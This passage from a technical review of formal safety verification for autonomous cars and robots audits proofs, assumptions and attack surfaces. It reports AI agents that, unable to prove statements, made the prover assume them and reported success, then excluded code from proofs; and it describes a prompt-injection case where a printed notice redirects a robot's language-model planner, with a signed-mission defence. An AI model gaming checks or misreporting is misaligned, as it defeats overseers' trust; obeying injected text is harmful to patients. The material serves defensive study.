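| Wide, fast curves | human | 28.9 m/s | 0.29% | 48% |

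Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and conclude that the guarantees apply most of the time. That conclusion holds for the PD controllers on the two slower courses. On the fast course, the motion test failed 66% of the time, so the proof covered only about a third of the drive. For the rest of that drive, the evidence that the car was safe comes from simulation.

The proof assumes perfect sensing and trustworthy waypoints. An attacker who takes control of the route planner can put a waypoint inside a wall, and the car can drive into the wall without failing either test.

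### The Autoware controller

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) tests this approach on the part of Autoware that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands. Autoware is an open-source platform for self-driving cars that is used in real vehicles.

This code is too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii adapted the waypoint model and proved it safe in KeYmaera X. The model permits any steering that keeps the car in a narrow corridor towards the target, and any acceleration that lets it arrive at the right speed. A second proof shows that the car can reach the target whenever it is moving and the target lies ahead. Ishii had to redo both proofs from scratch because KeYmaera X no longer includes some commands that the 2019 proofs used.

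Next, Ishii ran the real controller on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in two simulators. AWSIM models a car's physics in more detail than the other, which Ishii calls Simple. A script then checked the recordings in overlapping sections, each of which follows the car from one position to the waypoint it was aiming for. The script tested whether each section began in a state that the model allows, whether every command stayed within the model's limits, and whether the car reached the waypoint. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

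| Result | Simple | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Began outside the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Kept all limits and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Kept all limits but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a limit but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a limit and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Ishii got zeros with every tolerance tried and concludes from them that the monitor is sound. The safety proof predicts these zeros, since a car that stays in the corridor and passes the waypoint must come within the tolerance of it. But a car could also stay within all the limits and stop before the waypoint. The second proof doesn't exclude this, because it shows only that some permitted commands would bring the car to the waypoint. The zeros may not exclude it either, because Ishii left out sections that didn't cover the full path to the waypoint.

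Ishii treats violations mainly as a measure of the controller's accuracy. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the share of AWSIM sections that kept all limits and reached the waypoint fell to 43.7%, because the car often left the narrower corridor. Very loose tolerances also led to many violations, mostly of the acceleration rule. Tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed matched best, and Ishii takes these as the controller's actual accuracy.

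This is a sensible way to measure a controller, but to prevent accidents, an engineer has to set the tolerance from the free space on the road instead and treat a violation as a reason to brake.

Some violations deserve separate investigation. The controller's settings limit acceleration to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the recordings contain values of up to 2.5 m/s². Some AWSIM runs also failed for unknown reasons, often where the path curved sharply. Ishii excluded failed runs from the analysis, but an attacker who can choose the route could look for such curves.

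The monitor checked recordings after each drive, so it couldn't have prevented a crash. Ishii considers it fast enough to run during driving but leaves that for later work. The controller itself publishes the positions and waypoints that the monitor checks, so an attacker who captures the controller could send dangerous commands while publishing harmless data. To withstand attacks, a monitor needs its own sensor readings and access to the commands that reach the actuators.

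### Safe-ROS and the nuclear-inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a verified safety system to a robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of programs and middleware. Ordinary ROS software plans the robot's path. A separate program, the safety agent, reads the laser distance sensor, and a third program, the interceptor, sits between the planner and the motors.

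The team implemented one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They verified it in two parts. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, showed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, showed that the interceptor's logic sends a speed of zero whenever it has received a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

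In simulation, the safety system stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the path planner. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time they moved cones and barrels into its way.

The proved property is much weaker than the requirement. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker can't express one, so a robot that stops an hour after the collision would satisfy the property. The property also concerns what the agent believes, not what the robot does. In the printed test environment, the agent never receives the belief that it is too close, so the property would hold there trivially.

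The 5 cm threshold also does not vary with speed. At 1 m/s, the robot would have to brake at 10 m/s² to stop within 5 cm, even if it reacted instantly.

Benjumea and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and state many of its limits themselves:

- The proofs don't cover sensor errors, message delays or inaccurate motors.
- Nobody has verified the operating system or the ROS middleware to the relevant safety standards.
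- The safety system shares its computer and its laser sensor with the software it supervises.
- Stopping isn't always safe, for example if the robot stops next to a hazard.
- They haven't shown that the robot as a whole is safe.
- A simple hardware switch could do the same job as the present agent.

The shared parts matter even more if someone attacks the robot. An attacker who falsifies the laser readings deceives both the path planner and the safety agent, and one who takes over the computer can switch the safety agent off.

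The stop signal is another weak point. In the Dafny model, a stop request stays in force until the interceptor receives a message that cancels it, so a rogue program on the middleware could send that message and set the robot moving again. The paper, however, describes the real interceptor as resuming normal driving once no new stop signals arrive. If so, an attacker could restart the robot just by blocking the agent's messages, and the Dafny proof does not cover the real interceptor. A safer design would let the robot move only while it keeps receiving fresh, authenticated permission from the agent, so that blocking the messages would stop it.

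## Auditing the assumptions a proof rests on

Logicians call a valid proof vacuous if it shows nothing about the machine. Earlier examples are the proof about a program with no runs and the Safe-ROS proof in its printed test environment. A reviewer should look for vacuous proofs first, because they give no reason to trust the controller even if the other assumptions are accurate.

*On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) studies two modelling errors that allow a faulty driving controller to have a valid safety proof in KeYmaera X.

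### An obstacle that moves out of the way

In their model, the environment places an obstacle, the everyday driving software requests an acceleration, a safety controller checks the request, and the car moves. Slightly simplified and written in the notation of the car, the first faulty version is:

```
( d := * ; ?(2Bd ≥ v²) ;
  a := * ; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) ;
  if not (d ≥ vε + Aε²/2) then a := −B ;
  the car moves for at most ε seconds
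)*
```

The first line lets the obstacle appear at any distance from which the car can still stop. This seems reasonable, since no controller could avoid an obstacle that appears one metre ahead. The mistake is in the third line. Like the short-sighted monitor described earlier, it checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle before the next decision.

KeYmaera X still proved the original model safe. Suppose the obstacle is 40.5 m away and the car accelerates. After 0.1 s, the car is 38.49 m from the obstacle and needs 40.80 m to stop. If the obstacle hasn't moved, the test in the first line fails and the model discards the run, leaving only runs in which the obstacle has jumped at least 2.3 m farther away. If the obstacle were a parked lorry, the real car would keep accelerating and hit it at about 23 m/s.

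Selvaraj and colleagues exclude this error with an extra condition. The designer lists moves that the environment must always be free to make, such as leaving the obstacle where it is. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the environment must then have a run that makes each of these moves. If e is the obstacle's position and R(e, e₁) means that a move from e to e₁ is on the list, the condition is

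invariant ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩(e = e₁).

The faulty proof uses the invariant d ≥ 0. A car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from the obstacle satisfies this invariant, but the environment can't leave the obstacle there, so the condition fails. The stronger invariant 2Bd ≥ v² meets the condition. The faulty controller doesn't preserve that invariant, so the safety proof now correctly fails.

A simpler repair is to add a branch in which the environment does nothing. The original car program needs neither repair, because only the car's own motion changes d.

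Threat models can contain the same error. If a designer represents an intrusion detector by a test that discards every run in which the detector would raise an alarm, the proof covers only attackers who stay hidden and does not cover what the car does after an alarm. The model should instead have a separate branch for the alarm.

### A controller that is never needed

The second faulty model keeps the bad check and adds an assumption that the everyday driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car farther in one interval than its braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away when the controller decides, so the car can't reach it before the next decision. KeYmaera X can prove this model safe even with the safety controller deleted, so the proof provides no evidence about the controller.

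The printed model allows even fewer behaviors than that. The car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the new assumption prevents it from accelerating and it never moves.

To reveal the problem, Selvaraj and colleagues require a state that satisfies the invariant but from which the system would violate it if the controller were absent. The original car has such states. For example, when it is 42 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, an unchecked request to accelerate makes a collision unavoidable. Proving that the model has at least one safe run wouldn't be enough, because a parked car also has safe runs.

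| Model | Safety proof alone | With the extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle has to move away | succeeds | fails |
| The controller is never needed | succeeds | fails |
| Corrected controller | succeeds | succeeds with the stronger invariant |

A published model of the European Train Control System also passed both checks. The second check is fairly weak, because a model passes if the controller matters in just one state. A model could pass and still leave out most of the dangerous situations.

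### Finding empty proofs automatically

Another way to find these errors is to record which assumptions a proof uses. *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) gives rules that do this at every step of a proof. If safety follows from the limits on the physics alone, the proof does not depend on the controller. This would happen if an engineer added d > 0 to the conditions under which the car moves, because the model would then stop time just before every collision.

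An unused assumption can also point to something missing from the model. In one example by Dotzel and colleagues, a skydiver may keep the parachute closed only above 100 m, but the proof that the landing is slow enough does not use this rule. In the model, the parachute takes full effect the moment it opens. A real parachute needs time and height to slow the fall, so an auditor should ask whether the model is too simple before deleting the rule.

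Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test in which a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, so the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added this test after a human-readable translation of one theorem looked faithful even though the theorem's assumptions could not all be true. In *Vero* (2026), an AI model found two contradictory specifications for a function that decodes characters. Both had passed manual review.

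The auditor should also check that nobody has skipped part of the proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write and verify security software. When one agent couldn't prove some of the required statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, an agent excluded code from the proof instead. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system in which AI agents help prove that programs meet their deadlines, guards against such shortcuts by checking that the agent has left the original statement unchanged and has actually proved it.

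### What researchers assume

Once a proof has passed these tests, its assumptions determine whether it applies to a real machine. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states that if the model has a property and the assumptions hold for the real system, the real system has the property too.

They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance. They marked 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in the text, then labelled the assumptions with 14 kinds of label, which they grouped into four categories. An assumption could have several labels, so the shares below are of the 637 labels assigned.

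| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the form of the equations, how well they match the system |
| External constraints | 19.0% | other road users, human behaviour, faults and attacks |
| Physical | 18.7% | starting states, actuator limits, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | noise, delays, missed obstacles |

Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of guarantee labels. Many safety guarantees, including the car's, hold only from certain starting states. Li and colleagues also found that papers often don't state their sensing assumptions, even when their results depend on accurate measurements. This is a serious gap for anyone concerned with attacks on sensors.

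The survey doesn't show how often security papers make this mistake, because Li and colleagues excluded those papers. They labelled the assumptions by hand and warn that they may have given the broadest label, for properties of the mathematical model, to some assumptions about sensing. They also studied published papers, so they may have missed checks that engineers made on the assumptions in deployed systems.

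### Evidence for each kind of assumption

For an audit, it helps to sort assumptions by the evidence they need. The car with a trusted monitor relies on at least these:

| Kind | Assumption | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Brake tests with a full load, worn tyres and wet roads |
| Environment | The obstacle doesn't move towards the car | Limits on where the car drives, or a model with moving obstacles |
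| Sensing | The measured distance and speed are correct | Error measurements in bad weather, independent sensors |
| Timing | Decisions come at most 0.1 s apart and take effect immediately | A proof that every task meets its deadline, delay measurements under heavy load |
| Attacker | The attacker controls only the planner | A list of every way into the system, attacks by a team with inside access |
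| Trusted parts | The monitor, kernel, clock and brakes work as specified | Proofs about the code, hardware tests, control over updates |

Small violations of an assumption can matter. Suppose the car accelerates when the obstacle is 42.82 m away, which the rule barely allows, but the obstacle is rolling towards the car at 1 m/s. Even if the car brakes fully from the next decision on, the two collide at a relative speed of about 6.5 m/s.

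Tests can disprove an assumption such as "the brakes always deliver 5 m/s²", but can't prove it for every road. The auditor should ask how the tests covered the worst conditions and what margin the designer added for untested conditions. Li and colleagues recommend showing how a guarantee changes as its assumptions get weaker.

Some assumptions can also be checked while the machine is running. For each, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the signal to watch, how often to update it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. Monitoring is useful only if the response can meet its deadline. Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that periodic checks can't protect against failures that happen too quickly. For instance, a daily brake test wouldn't detect brakes that overheated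 after the test.

### True theorems that miss the harm

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem may be about the wrong property. In Philipp's project, the verifier proved all 49,280 required statements, but none of them covered the order of two inputs in the calculation of the keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. An AI agent had swapped those inputs, and the first encrypted message failed when the team tested the software with another SSH program.

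An auditor can search for such gaps by trying to write a program that is clearly wrong but meets the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) assigns this task to AI agents. Its audit rejected between a third and two thirds of the AI-written specifications, depending on the setting. For the car, a controller that brakes hard when the road ahead is empty would meet the specification, because the safe set ignores the vehicles behind.

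The settings of a safety mechanism also need an audit. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that ordinary task requests could lead humanoid robots with safety filters into collisions.

A robot can also do harm without moving dangerously. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot told by an operator to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice redirecting all deliveries to Station 103. The language model that plans the route treats the notice as a new instruction, and the robot goes to the wrong station. A proof that the robot never collides still holds, but the medicine doesn't reach the patient who needs it.

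AuthGuard-R adds a second check. The operator signs a digital description of the mission, which lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. A program outside the language model compares every proposed action with this description, while a separate safety check tests for physical danger. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks. Text in the camera's view can influence the plan but can't change the signed destination.

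Chepuri and Srivastava tested two language models in 240 simulated attacks. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 of them, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The experiments used symbolic actions, not a moving robot. In an early run, AuthGuard-R enforced the mission correctly as written but approved an unwanted return to base, because the mission did not require the battery to be low first.

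The paper names the parts that must be trustworthy:

- the program that turns the operator's request into a structured mission, and the one that encodes the mission for signing
- the storage for the signing keys
- the authorisation check and the safety check
- the record of active and completed missions
- the clock
- the software that estimates the robot's position and surroundings
- the emergency controller.

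This list is useful, but an auditor should extend it. It omits the program that translates the language model's output into standard actions, although the paper elsewhere describes that step as part of the trusted path. If this program translated "go to Station 103" as "go to Station 101", the authorisation check would approve it. The list also omits the low-level controller that moves the robot, which the threat model assumes the attacker can't modify.

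### An audit of the car's brakes

The car's theorem uses one symbol, B, for two different things: the braking value stored in the software and the braking that the road allows. The auditor's first step is to separate them, as Xiang and colleagues did for the true and measured distance. Let B be the value in the software and b the real braking. Under full braking, the margin 2Bd − v² then changes at the rate

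−2Bv + 2bv = 2v(b − B).

The assumption to check is that the real brakes are never weaker than the software expects (b ≥ B). If this holds, the margin never shrinks and the proof still works.

On the wet road described earlier, b is 4 m/s² while the software uses B = 5, so stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m instead of 40 m. The margin now shrinks as the car brakes, so the stopping condition is no longer an invariant. The starting condition is also unreliable. With 45 m left at 20 m/s, the software calculates that the car can stop in time, but it can't because it needs 50 m.

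The auditor next calculates how far the obstacle must be for the car to accelerate safely for 0.1 s:

| Speed | The software requires | The wet road requires | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.4 m | 14.0 m | 2.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 42.8 m | 53.0 m | 10.2 m |
| 30 m/s | 94.2 m | 117.0 m | 22.8 m |

The rule has almost no tolerance for weak brakes. If the car accelerates when it is 43 m away and moving at 20 m/s, the brakes must then deliver at least 4.98 m/s² to prevent a collision, so a shortfall of half a percent is enough to cause one. A runtime check like ModelPlex's model monitor would detect the weak brakes too late.

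The theorem holds for every positive value of B, so the designer can make the repair without a new proof by setting B to 4 and requiring 53.0 m before letting the car accelerate from 20 m/s. The car is then also safe on a dry road, where its brakes are stronger than the software expects. But on ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would need 206 m. The designer must either plan for that distance or limit the claim to roads where the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². In the second case, the car also needs a reliable way to recognise other roads before it drives on them.

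### A checklist

Gopinath suggests marking each assumption as established, violated or unknown. The same three labels work for the questions below.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the proof complete, with no unproved steps or changes to the statement? | There is no theorem yet. |
| Can the model reach danger if someone removes the controller? | The proof gives no evidence that the controller works. |
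| Can the environment and the attacker always continue what they were doing? | The claim may cover only cooperative surroundings. |
| Does the safe set exclude the harm in question? | The theorem may be true, but it doesn't address that harm. |
| Do the plant, sensing and timing values cover the worst conditions? | The claim holds only within the tested range, or the designer must recalculate with worse values. |
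| Does the threat model include every part that an attacker can reach? | The claim covers a weaker attacker than the real one. |
| Is there evidence for every trusted part? | The claim depends on an unsupported assumption about that part. |
| Has the system stayed the same since the last audit? | The auditor must check every answer that the change affects. |

An "unknown" also limits the claim. If nobody has tested the brakes in the rain, the designer can claim safety only for dry roads. The last question takes continuing work, because engineers still maintain safety arguments largely by hand. New tyres, for example, require another brake test. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes maintaining these arguments by hand as costly and prone to error.
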